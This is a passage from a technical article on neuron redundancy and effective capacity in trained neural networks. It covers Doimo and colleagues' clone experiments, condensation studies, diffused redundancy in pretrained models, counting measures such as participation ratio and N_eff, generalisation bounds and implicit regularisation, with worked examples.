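Very small subsets did badly, and each extra neuron helped a lot. Above a critical size, a random subset could classify almost all the training images correctly by itself. A subset at least this large is a clone, because it carries almost all the information in the layer.

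| Task | Final neurons | Smallest clone | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 512 | about 50 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | 14 |

The critical sizes are approximate. In an appendix, Doimo and colleagues give 64 for CIFAR-10 and 128 for CIFAR-100.

Beyond the critical size, the test error kept falling as the subset grew, roughly as

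error(w) ≈ error_∞ + c/√w,

where c is a constant and error_∞ is the error of 20 of the widest networks averaged together. Halving the gap to error_∞ therefore takes four times as many neurons. Complete networks of different widths, each trained from scratch, followed nearly the same curve. On CIFAR-100, their test accuracy rose from 75.7% with 128 final neurons to 81.9% with 1,024.

### What a clone contains

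Doimo and colleagues tested how much of the layer a subset captures by predicting every neuron's activation from a weighted sum of the subset's activations. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in the activations that the predictions account for. R² rose almost in proportion to the subset's size up to about 6 neurons for MNIST, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 60 for CIFAR-100, then levelled off close to 1. About 100 neurons in the CIFAR-10 network are thus enough to predict nearly all the variation in the activations of the other 412.

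This is possible because the activations don't fill the space available to them. The intrinsic dimension in the table is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the activations lie. It sets a lower limit on the size of a clone, but clones can be much larger, partly because a weighted sum can't follow curves. A circle, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of one, but reproducing it with weighted sums takes two coordinates.

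They also examined the residuals, the parts of the activations that the subset failed to predict. If a subset lacks some feature of the images, all the neurons that respond to that feature will have large residuals on the same images, so their residuals will be correlated. Small subsets did leave correlated residuals. Above the critical size, the average correlation dropped almost to zero, and the residuals looked like independent noise in each neuron.

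None of this requires individual neurons to be near-copies of one another. Suppose each of 512 neurons computes a different random mixture of the same 12 quantities. Almost any 12 neurons then determine the other 500, although most pairs of neurons respond quite differently. The 2021 tests showed only that large random groups of neurons are interchangeable, although *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) describes the result as showing groups of nearly identical neurons. Condensation is a claim about single neurons, so it needs separate evidence.

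### Why noisy copies are better than exact ones

If extra neurons were exact copies, they would do no harm, but they wouldn't help either. Noisy copies can help, provided that their errors differ. Suppose k clones each estimate the same quantity f, and clone i gives f + eᵢ. Each error eᵢ has mean zero and variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. The average of the k estimates is f plus the average error. To find the variance of that average error, add k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of rs², then divide by k²:

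Var = [ks² + k(k − 1)rs²] / k² = s²(r + (1 − r)/k).

With 16 clones and uncorrelated errors (r = 0), the variance falls to s²/16, or 0.0625s², and the typical error falls to s/4. With r = 0.3, the variance is s²(0.3 + 0.7/16), or about 0.344s². Averaging 16 such clones therefore reduces the variance slightly less than averaging three independent ones would, and adding more clones cannot bring it below 0.3s². With r = 1, averaging does not reduce the variance at all.

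The word "correlated" can mislead here, because neurons with strongly correlated activations can still have uncorrelated errors. If the shared signal has variance 9 and each neuron's own error has variance 1, the correlation between two activations is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, even when r = 0. Averaging the activations preserves the shared signal and removes most of the error.

Doimo and colleagues think this is why test error keeps falling with width. Once a layer is wide enough to hold every useful feature, extra neurons repeat those features, each with its own noise, and the output averages over the copies. Dividing the widths in the table by the clone sizes gives about ten separate clones in the MNIST network and five in each of the others.

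The measurements only partly support this account, because the residuals are differences from the full layer's activations rather than from the correct answers. All the clones in a network depend on the same earlier layers and the same training images, so they can share mistakes that averaging won't remove.

The 1/√w rate is also hard to interpret. The typical error of an average falls as 1/√k, but the share of misclassified images need not fall at the same rate. Small random shifts in a network's output will correct the classification of some borderline images and make others wrong. If these effects cancel to a first approximation, the extra classification error depends on the variance, which falls as 1/k. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues did find a rate of 1/W, where W is the width, in networks trained without weight decay. Doimo and colleagues suggest that weight decay and feature learning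 might explain the difference, but they don't derive the 1/√w rate from a theory.

### When clones form

In the CIFAR-10 network, clones formed in two stages over 200 epochs of training. During the first 160 epochs, the residuals became steadily less correlated, and most of the improvement in test error occurred. At about epoch 160, the full network reached zero training error. Over the next 20 epochs, random subsets of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error, while subsets of 64 levelled off just short of it. Test error fell slightly during this second stage and then stopped improving.

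The late improvement was larger on CIFAR-100. Between epochs 150 and 185, test error fell from 19.4% to about 17.7%, although the full network already misclassified fewer than 0.1% of its training images. As with grokking, something other than the fit to the training data must have improved. The clones may not have caused the improvement, because the training schedule also lowered the step size towards zero over the same epochs.

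Clones did not form when Doimo and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network without weight decay. The residuals stayed correlated throughout, and the error of random subsets no longer followed the 1/√w curve. A DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones, behaved the same way. The result without weight decay agrees with the theory and small experiments in which weight decay drives condensation. But the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained without weight decay still generalised, so generalisation can't always depend on clones.

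Stopping training early or using a dataset too hard to fit also prevented clones from forming fully. On ImageNet, Doimo and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network, with up to 8,192 neurons in the final hidden layer, four times the usual number. The largest still misclassified about 8% of the training images. Even 4,096 of its neurons could not reproduce the whole layer, and the residuals did not become less correlated during training.

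Width still improved accuracy on ImageNet, from 77.6% for the standard ResNet50 to 79.5% for the widest version. These networks were overparameterised even though they didn't interpolate. Averaging over clones can't explain why their extra width helped.

Doimo and colleagues also widened only the last layer of a narrow Wide-ResNet, and test error stayed about the same. When they fixed a DenseNet's last layer at 128 neurons and widened the earlier layers, test error fell at about the usual rate. As few as 16 neurons in the last layer were enough to fit almost all the training images. The benefit therefore comes from widening the network as a whole rather than from adding neurons to average over at the end.

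### Similarity between individual neurons

A more direct test of condensation is to compare neurons in pairs. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

D(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|),

where u and v are the weights of two neurons, or their activations over a set of images. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Xu, Zhang and Zhou applied it to ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet that classifies about 73% of test images correctly. In a convolutional layer, each filter acts as a neuron. The filters in the last convolutional layer fell into visible groups with similar weights, as did their outputs on 512 images. The first convolutional layer showed no such pronounced grouping. So a network can contain similar neurons on the same dataset where Doimo and colleagues found no clones. The two tests measure different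 things, since a layer can contain many similar neurons and still have a few rare ones that most random subsets miss.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter test in *Stochastic Collapse*, comparing both the incoming and outgoing weights of neurons. They examined VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Several layers contained large clusters of neurons nearly identical in both sets of weights, while others showed little clustering. In VGG-16, the share of distinct neurons dropped sharply where the width doubles from 256 to 512, as one would expect if the extra neurons were surplus.

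Training with larger steps usually left fewer distinct neurons. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the random variation in SGD's small batches. Two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical. When two neurons are nearly identical, the difference between them changes by random amounts proportional to its size. Repeated changes of this kind tend to shrink the difference, just as a 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves 75% of the original amount. If the random variation is strong enough, it can pull the neurons together even when keeping them apart would lower the training loss.

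Their networks used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, because ReLU's scaling symmetry would have complicated the comparison. If two neurons become identical, their errors do too (r = 1), so averaging them brings no benefit. Such a collapse could simplify a network, but it can't produce the noise reduction that Doimo and colleagues describe.

Neurons that are similar enough should also be replaceable by their average. Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025) tried this on trained networks in *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress*. They found many correlated pairs of channels (the outputs of convolutional filters) in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They grouped channels with similar weights and replaced each group with one average channel, without using training data or training the network further.

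Simple averaging reduced the network's accuracy because the averaged activations varied too little from image to image. If N activations each have variance 1 and the correlation between any two is ρ, the formula for clones gives their average a variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/N. Exact copies, with ρ = 1, would lose no variance, so the loss shows that many of the merged channels were only partly alike. Wang and colleagues had to rescale the activations to recover accuracy.

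*Cut Less, Fold More* (Saukh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared merging similar neurons with deleting those with the smallest weights, across more than 1,000 trained image models. At equal size, merging usually preserved more accuracy, especially under heavy compression. The advantage narrowed under some training settings and occasionally reversed.

Merging neurons can beat deleting them even in a network with no duplicates, so its success is weaker evidence for duplicates than it seems. Saukh and colleagues prove that, for any choice of neurons to delete, merging them all into one average neuron instead stays at least as close to the original weights. This holds for any weights, even random ones, because the average of several vectors is always at least as close to them overall as zero is.

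Studies also disagree about which layers are most redundant. Xu, Zhang and Zhou found more similarity in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 than in the first. *Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix* (2025) found that in fully connected networks with two hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-100, redundancy built up in the first layer and stayed comparatively low in the second. The studies used different networks and measures, so neither pattern is likely to hold for every architecture.

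### Diffuse redundancy in pretrained networks

Engineers often take a network trained on one large dataset and reuse its last hidden layer for another task. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested how much of that layer the new task needs. They kept a random subset of neurons, froze the network, and trained a new linear classifier on the subset's activations. This test is easier than the 2021 one, which allowed no retraining.

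With 20% of the final neurons of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 came within 5% of what the whole layer achieved. Different random subsets of the same size gave almost the same result, so the useful information was spread throughout the layer. Nanda and colleagues call this diffused redundancy. They measured it as the share of neurons that one can discard at random while keeping at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy:

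| Network trained on ImageNet | Final neurons | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

(The ViTs are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Flowers and Pets are sets of photographs with 102 and 37 classes.)

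The same ResNet50 can lose 90% of its final neurons on CIFAR-10 but only 20% on Flowers. The amount of redundancy therefore depends on the task, and harder tasks generally leave less of it. This helps reconcile these results with the absence of clones on ImageNet, where the network has to separate 1,000 classes. When Nanda and colleagues discarded neurons, accuracy fell mainly on a few classes, which average accuracy does not show.

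Narrower final layers had less redundancy. A ResNet50 with eight final neurons needed about 90% of them. One would expect this if a layer first learns the features it needs and then repeats them.

Random subsets containing more than about 20% of the layer's neurons did about as well as the same number of principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. These subsets therefore captured nearly as much useful variation as that many dimensions can hold. This is consistent with the neurons being different mixtures of a few underlying quantities, and doesn't require them to be nearly identical.

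Dropout makes neurons condense in small networks, but it hardly changed the diffused redundancy at any strength from 0.1 to 0.8. A penalty on correlations between activations also hardly changed it. If the redundancy consisted mainly of similar pairs of neurons, we would expect that penalty to reduce it.

Some evidence of the same effect comes from outside image recognition. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Takeshita and colleagues of text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent passages of text for search and classification. The study found that removing up to half of the numbers at random did little harm.

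### Can several narrow networks replace a wide one?

If a wide network only averaged over copies of a narrow one, a collection of narrow networks should do as well. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?* (Duzgun, Jelassi and Li, 2024) tested this with VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small transformer on a text classification task. They reduced the width of every layer by the same factor, trained many narrow networks from different random initialisations, and concatenated their final activations. The narrow networks together had at least as many parameters as the wide one.

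They then tried to predict each of the wide network's final activations from a weighted sum of the narrow networks' activations. For comparison, they did the same with a second wide network trained from a different random start. Networks half as wide did about as well as the second wide network, but those an eighth or a sixteenth as wide did clearly worse. A linear classifier trained on the combined activations of these narrowest networks was also less accurate than one trained on the wide network's activations.

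The narrow networks could not predict part of the wide network's activations, and adding that part to the narrow networks' activations raised their accuracy. The wide network also failed to capture some of what the narrow networks had learned, but adding that part to the wide network's activations did not improve its accuracy.

Duzgun and colleagues built an artificial task to show how this can happen. Each input contains five signals, s₁ to s₅, each equal to +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of s₁ + s₂ + s₃s₄s₅. A network that learns only s₁ and s₂ gets 75% right, because the two signals agree half the time, which settles the label, and when they disagree the network is right half the time by chance. The last three signals are useful only together, since any two of them give no information about the product of all three.

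Networks with 100 neurons in the first layer averaged 74% accuracy on new data, and none of the 300 trained learned the last three signals. Averaging these networks couldn't help, because they all lacked the same features. Networks with 10,000 or more first-layer neurons got everything right. At the start of training, a narrow network has very few neurons that respond to each signal, and weight decay can switch these off before the network has learned all three. A wide network has enough of these neurons that some stay active.

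These findings are compatible with the clone experiments if extra neurons supply missing features in networks that are too narrow, and mostly repeat existing features only in wider ones. ResNet-18 has 512 neurons in its final hidden layer. At an eighth or a sixteenth of its width it has 64 or 32, fewer than the 100 or so that made a clone on CIFAR-10, while at half width it has 256, well above that number. This comparison is rough because Doimo and colleagues measured the 100 in a different architecture.

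*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) found a similar change in an artificial task where a student network imitates a teacher. It counted the independent directions needed to recover a trained student's performance. While the student was narrower than the teacher, each extra neuron, with its 21 parameters, added 10.8 directions. Once the student was as wide as the teacher, each extra neuron added only 1.7. On MNIST, the count grew roughly in proportion to the width, with no such slowdown. Those networks may still have been learning new features, but averaging over noisy copies could also have raised the count, since each copy that lowers the error matters a little to performance.

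Bi and colleagues argue that networks generalise best with an intermediate level of redundancy, because too little loses structure in the data and too much makes the neurons collapse onto one another. Their experiments with masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, showed such a peak. But they designed those experiments to illustrate their theory rather than to compare performance across many models, so it is unknown whether ordinary classifiers have such an optimum.

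## Measuring the capacity a trained network uses

Trained neurons are rarely exact copies of each other, so the number of distinct neurons in a layer depends on how different two neurons must be to count as distinct. Many researchers instead count the large eigenvalues or singular values of a matrix that describes the network. These values measure the matrix's size along each of its main directions. Four kinds of matrix are in common use, and they can give very different counts for the same network.

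| Matrix | What its entries record |
|---|---|
| Covariance of activations | How two neurons' activations vary together across inputs |
| Jacobian | How much the output for one example changes when one parameter changes slightly |
| Hessian | How the loss curves as the parameters change |
| Weight matrix | The weights between one layer and the next |

Suppose 100 ReLU neurons read a single input with weight 1 but have different biases. Their weight matrix, excluding biases, has rank 1, yet the neurons compute 100 different functions, each with its kink in a different place. Given enough inputs, no neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the others', so the covariance of the activations has rank 100.

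### Directions in the activations

The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the activation covariance are the variances along its principal components. The participation ratio turns them into a count:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly D. Take 100 neurons in four equal groups of exact copies, and suppose that each activation has variance 1 and that different groups are uncorrelated. All the entries in a group's 25 × 25 block of the covariance matrix are 1, so the block has one eigenvalue of 25 and 24 of zero. The whole matrix has four eigenvalues of 25, and

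PR = (4 × 25)² / (4 × 25²) = 10,000 / 2,500 = 4.

This matches the layer's effective width only because the groups are equal and uncorrelated. With groups of 70, 10, 10 and 10 neurons, the ratio drops to 1.9. A low ratio also doesn't show that neurons have condensed, because it is just under 4 for 100 distinct neurons that each compute a different random mixture of four independent quantities.

Unlike rank, the participation ratio hardly changes when a little noise is added. If each of the 100 neurons has a shared group signal with variance 9 and its own noise with variance 1, the covariance has full rank, with four eigenvalues equal to 226 and 96 equal to 1, but the participation ratio is only 4.9.

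Papers define "effective rank" differently. *Differential Functionalism* (2026), a paper on conscious experience, uses the term for the participation ratio. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which examines how alike language models are, uses it for exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is each eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. This second measure is more sensitive to many small eigenvalues than the participation ratio is, and gives 7.4 for the noisy example. The matrix being measured can also differ. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies the participation ratio to both activations and weights.

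The number of inputs and neurons also affects the result. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that a measurement from P inputs and Q neurons follows roughly

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR_true,

where PR_true is the value for unlimited inputs and neurons. The formula assumes that all three numbers are large and that no input or neuron has much larger activations than the others. If the true value is 100, then 200 images and 512 neurons give about 59. Even with unlimited images, 64 neurons would give 39 and 512 would give 84. A wider layer can therefore appear to use more dimensions when it only provides a larger sample of the same kinds of neuron. Chun and colleagues remove most of this bias by leaving out the terms in which the same input or neuron appears twice.

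### Parameters that the data determine

Another count asks how many directions in parameter space the data have pinned down. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, apply it to the Hessian. For a matrix with eigenvalues λᵢ and a chosen constant α > 0,

N_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α).

An eigenvalue much larger than α adds nearly 1, and one much smaller adds nearly 0. Suppose a matrix has eigenvalues 100, 10 and 1, and another 97 equal to 0.01. With α = 1,

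N_eff = 0.990 + 0.909 + 0.500 + 97 × 0.0099 ≈ 3.4.

The 97 tiny eigenvalues together add 0.96 to N_eff, almost as much as the largest one. N_eff depends heavily on α. With α = 0.01, the same matrix has an N_eff of about 51. Its participation ratio, which needs no such constant, is 1.2.

In Bayesian linear regression, N_eff measures how much the data reduce uncertainty about the parameters. If the noise has variance 1 and each parameter has variance 1/α before any data arrive, the data reduce the variance along a direction with eigenvalue λ to 1/(λ + α), which removes a fraction λ/(λ + α) of it. N_eff is the sum of these fractions. Each fraction is less than 1, and n examples can reduce the variance along at most n directions, so N_eff can never exceed n however many parameters the model has.

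Different weights can give a neural network the same function but different Hessians. For example, a network with a single output aw and loss ½(aw − 1)² computes the same thing with weights a = 1, w = 1 as with a = 0.1, w = 10. At both settings the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and a² + w², so with α = 1, N_eff is 0.67 for the first and 0.99 for the second. The weights of ReLU networks can be rescaled in the same way, so Maddox and colleagues compare only networks with the same parameterisation. They proposed that, among such networks with equally low training loss, those with lower N_eff should generalise better, and tested this on double descent.

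The different counts are closely related when training changes only the output weights. The derivative of the output with respect to an output weight is the corresponding neuron's activation, so the Jacobian is a table of activations. With squared error, the Hessian is then proportional to the matrix of average products of activations, which is their covariance matrix without the means subtracted. In this case, correlated neurons reduce the number of parameters the data can determine. This simple relation does not hold when the earlier layers are trained too.

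### Early attempts to count what a network uses

Kruschke (1989), in *Distributed bottlenecks for improved generalization in back-propagation networks*, deliberately made neurons respond alike. Researchers had found that a bottleneck, a hidden layer with fewer neurons than the layer before it, sometimes improved generalisation. But the right size was hard to guess, and small networks got stuck more often during training and were more vulnerable to noise and damage. Kruschke therefore kept all the neurons and constrained their weights.

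If the weight matrix W into a layer has rank R, it factors as W = UV, as though the signal passed through an extra layer of R linear neurons. For example, 100 neurons that read 50 inputs through a matrix of rank 4 ignore changes in the inputs along 46 of the 50 directions. Kruschke distinguished low rank from having few distinct neurons, which limits how many bumps the function can have in the remaining directions. To encourage both, he added a term to the objective that drew neurons with positively correlated inputs together and pushed those with negatively correlated inputs apart, while weight decay kept the weights from growing without limit. In condensation, by contrast, neurons become alike without a term that rewards similarity.

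Moody (1991), in *The Effective Number of Parameters*, related the count to prediction error. For squared error and noise of variance σ², he derived the approximation

expected test error ≈ expected training error + 2σ² p_eff / n.

His formula for p_eff combines the Jacobian with the inverse of the Hessian. At a minimum of the training objective, this amounts to

p_eff = Σ ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ,

the total sensitivity of the fitted values ŷᵢ to their own training targets yᵢ. A parameter counts only to the extent that it lets the model follow its targets. In a linear model with weight decay of strength λ, p_eff is the sum of κ/(κ + λ), where the κ are eigenvalues of JᵀJ and J is the Jacobian. This is N_eff again, and it falls from the full number of parameters towards zero as weight decay gets stronger.

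Moody tested the formula on training sets of 50 points, using sums of three S-shaped functions both to generate the data and to fit it. The full p_eff predicted the measured gap between training and test error to within experimental error. The linear version did so only under very strong weight decay, so the model's curvature mattered as well as its Jacobian.

Andreas Weigend and David Rumelhart used singular values to study hidden neurons in *The effective dimension of the space of hidden units* (1991). They found that the effective ranks of the activations and the weights became equal as training converged. According to Caruana and colleagues, Weigend later found in *On Overfitting and the Effective Number of Hidden Units* (1993) that a network learns a problem's eigenvectors one after another, beginning with the first. The number of directions in use therefore grows during training.

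That agrees with the growing number of groups in networks with small starting weights, although under weight decay, neurons merge late in training and reduce the number of groups. "Reduced capacity" in a trained network therefore means only that it uses fewer directions than its parameters allow, and the number it uses may have been rising until training ended.

### Counting by changing the labels

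Generalised degrees of freedom, which the statistician Jianming Ye introduced in the 1990s, are closely related to Moody's p_eff but need neither a Jacobian nor a Hessian. They measure how far a model's prediction for an example moves when that example's target is changed slightly and the model is refitted. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, adapt this to yes-or-no outcomes. They flip a few labels at a time, retrain, and use regression to estimate how strongly each fitted value follows its own label.

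Their networks were small, with 2, 5 or 10 hidden neurons. In one set of simulations, a network with 26 parameters learned from 200 examples whose labels had no relation to the inputs. Zhou and Landsittel compared the method with an estimate from cross-validation, which fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. The two agreed only when the fitted model described the data adequately. Otherwise, the cross-validation estimate became unstable.

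Sensitivity to labels is much less informative for a network that interpolates. If a network fits every label exactly, whatever the labels are, each fitted value changes by the same amount as its label, so each sensitivity is 1 and the total is n. A network that interpolates 50,000 examples therefore uses 50,000 degrees of freedom by this measure whether its labels are true or random, which fails the test that Zhang and colleagues set. The measure becomes useful when weight decay or early stopping prevents an exact fit.

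### Why a small count is not yet a guarantee

The classical guarantee depends on how many functions training could have produced, as well as on how simple the resulting function is. The guarantee for a small model trained from the start therefore cannot simply be applied to a network that fits its training data and is found afterwards to be simple by one of these measures.

A function that is wrong on 10% of new cases has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027, of classifying 100 random examples perfectly. But if training can choose among a million such functions, about 27 of them will fit perfectly on average. A perfect fit is then very weak evidence of low error on new cases, even if all million functions are simple.

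One can restore the guarantee by paying for the choice. Fix a list of M functions in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function on the list that fits all n examples has

error on new data ≤ (log M + log(1/δ)) / n.

With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is 3% for a single function and 17% for a list of a million. The log M term accounts for using the data to choose the function.

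When neurons are exact copies of one another, the bound is easy to calculate. If merging the copies in a two-layer network leaves four distinct neurons, the merged network belongs to the class of all four-neuron networks. That class can be defined before seeing the data, so the classical bound for it applies. The bound also needs a small correction because the number four was learned from the data. Giving each possible width k a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of the allowed failure probability δ adds only log 20, or about 3, to log(1/δ) for width four.

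Nearly identical neurons are harder to deal with, because merging them changes the network's function, and the guarantee then covers the merged network rather than the original. Compression bounds of the kind Wilson describes can handle such approximations. In a deep network, the earlier layers also still add a lot to the measured capacity after neurons in the last layer are merged.

Low-dimensional activations alone can be entirely uninformative about generalisation. A network could memorise random labels in ten classes by sending all the training images with the same label to a single point in its last layer. If the ten points are equally far apart, the participation ratio is 9, the same as for a network that had done this with the true labels. The last layer's activations are simple only because the earlier layers have memorised which image goes to which point. Any generalisation guarantee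 must therefore account for the capacity of those layers or use other data to check the result.

### Bounds from low-rank weights

A bound that holds for every possible setting of the weights has already paid for the choice. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, prove one that becomes smaller when the weight matrices have low rank. For a fully connected network with L layers of width W and rank r, the number of examples it requires grows roughly as

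W r L²,

whereas counting all the parameters gives about W²L². With four layers of width 512 and rank 10, these come to about 82,000 and 4.2 million. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful only for comparison. Even so, the smaller one exceeds the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

Real weight matrices usually have many small singular values rather than exact zeros. Ledent and colleagues therefore replace the rank with Σσᵢᵖ, where the σᵢ are the singular values and p is between 0 and 2. For singular values of 10, 1 and 0.01, the sum is about 101 when p = 2 and 2.9 when p = 0.1, and it approaches the rank, 3, as p goes to zero. A larger p gives less weight to tiny singular values but makes the bound depend more on the overall size of the weights. Because the theorem holds for every p at once, one can choose the best p for each layer after training. The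 theorem requires a bounded loss that can't change too abruptly. If the trained weights are measured relative to reference weights, such as their starting values, those reference weights must be fixed before seeing the data.

Low-rank activations can't simply replace low-rank weights in this argument. If the inputs to a layer span only r dimensions, some matrix of rank r gives the same outputs as the original weights on all of them. But if only the training inputs span r dimensions, that matrix may give different outputs from the original weights on a new input outside that space.

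### Bounds from the Jacobian

*Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Oymak, Fabian and colleagues, 2019) uses the Jacobian to take the labels into account. It splits the space of possible label vectors into an "information" space, which corresponds to the Jacobian's large singular values, and a "nuisance" space, which corresponds to the small ones. Gradient descent fits labels quickly in the information space and slowly in the nuisance space. In the paper's experiments, most of the true labels lay in the information space, while label noise fell in the nuisance space.

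Their theorem for two-layer networks bounds the classification error by several terms, one of which is 2√s, where s is the share of the label vector's squared length in the nuisance space. If s is 1%, this term alone is 0.2. With random labels and a small information space, we would expect almost all of the label vector to lie in the nuisance space. The term is then close to 2 and the bound is useless, as it should be for labels that can't be predicted. Predicting generalisation therefore requires knowing how well the labels line up with the directions of the large singular values, as well as how many large singular values there are.

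In this theorem, the split depends on the inputs and the network's random initialisation, so training hasn't selected it. This avoids the problem of choosing the split after training but leaves out any improvement in the features during training. The theorem assumes that the activation function is smooth and that only the input weights are trained.

Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, use the Jacobian at the end of training instead. They pay for the choice through stability: if replacing one training target hardly changes the predictions, then the choice can't have depended much on that target. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the output for example i with respect to the parameters, G the average of the matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ, and H the Hessian of the training loss including weight decay. Their effective dimension is

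d_eff = tr((H⁻¹G)²) = Σᵢⱼ (∂ŷᵢ/∂yⱼ)².

This measure adds up the squared sensitivities of every fitted value to every target, whereas Moody added up the sensitivities of each value to its own target. For a linear model it becomes Σ(μ/(μ + λ))², where the μ are eigenvalues of G and λ is the strength of weight decay. Squaring reduces the influence of small eigenvalues. With λ = 1, the matrix with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and ninety-seven of 0.01 gives 2.1, compared with an N_eff of 3.4.

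With Gaussian noise of variance σ² and half the squared error as the loss, Kharel and colleagues prove that

expected gap ≤ √(8σ² L_train d_eff / n) + 2σ² d_eff / n,

where L_train is the expected training loss and d_eff is also an average over the noise. They report that the bound agreed with the gaps in their experiments, but it is loose in ordinary linear regression. With 50 parameters, 1,000 examples, noise of variance 1 and negligible weight decay, the true expected gap is 0.05 and the bound is about 0.54.

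On artificial data with up to 100 clusters, the effective dimension d_eff was lower after training than at the start, which suggests that feature learning can compress the Jacobian. The theory also shows that d_eff is small when the gradients gᵢ form a few tight clusters. In a ReLU network, examples that activate the same neurons can have similar gradients, so having few activation patterns would help keep d_eff small. Nobody has proved, without strong assumptions about the data, that training produces few enough patterns.

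The theorem requires weight decay and assumes that the trained solution changes smoothly as the targets change, without jumping from one minimum to another. As in Moody's analysis, the "new data" are fresh noisy targets for the same training inputs. If the targets contain no noise, the gap between training error and error on the new data is zero, even for a lookup table that cannot predict outputs for other inputs. The result thus explains how a network can avoid fitting noise, but not how it classifies photographs outside its training set.

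### Bounds from the dimension of the embeddings

Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, do consider new inputs. An embedding is the list of activations that a layer produces for one input. If the embeddings occupy a low-dimensional region, a modest sample covers that region well, and an average over the sample is close to the average over all possible inputs. The main term in their bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings. This rate is multiplied by a factor for how sharply the rest of the network and the ideal predictor can respond to changes in the embedding.

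This rate is very slow unless d is small, because halving the term takes 2ᵈ times as many examples. Doimo and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of 12 for CIFAR-10, which would mean 4,096 times as many. Their estimator differs from the definition in the theorem, so this figure is only a rough guide. With 50,000 examples and d = 12, the factor n^(−1/d) is still 0.41, before multiplying by constants that may be large. The bound also assumes that the embeddings stay within a bounded region, and it includes a term for label information missing from the embeddings, a term that more data can't reduce.

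The theorem applies to a network that is fixed before the n examples arrive. The trained weights depend on the training images, so the embeddings of those images are not an independent sample, and Yu and colleagues measure dimension on held-out images instead. The bound includes a small logarithmic term for choosing the layer that makes it tightest, but no term for choosing the network, because that choice does not depend on the fresh data.

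A guarantee based on fresh labelled data doesn't need the dimension. If a fixed classifier is tested on 10,000 independent images, its true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above its test error rate, with 95% confidence, whatever its activations look like. The gap between training and test error is harder to bound. Yu and colleagues use training error in their experiments and find that lower dimension goes with better generalisation, but a theorem about a fixed network doesn't cover error on the data used to train it.

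## Second view: gradient descent picks simple solutions

An overparameterised model can usually fit its training examples exactly with infinitely many parameter settings. These settings all have equally low loss, so the training algorithm determines which one the model ends up with. If the algorithm tends to find simple solutions, it limits complexity much as an explicit penalty would, an effect called implicit regularisation.

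The idea explains nothing if "simple" only means "generalises well". Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* that one has to describe the favoured solutions without looking at test data. This is possible for linear models.

### The smallest solution

Suppose a model predicts w·x and is trained on squared error. The gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on that input, so every step adds multiples of the training inputs to w. If w starts at zero, it remains a weighted sum of those inputs.

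Now suppose that training ends at an exact fit w*, and let v be any other exact fit. Both give the same output on every training input, so (v − w*)·xᵢ = 0 for all i. The difference v − w* is therefore at right angles to every training input, and also to w*, which is a weighted sum of them. By Pythagoras's theorem,

|v|² = |w*|² + |v − w*|².

So w* is shorter than every other exact fit. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) uses the same argument to prepare for a harder problem.

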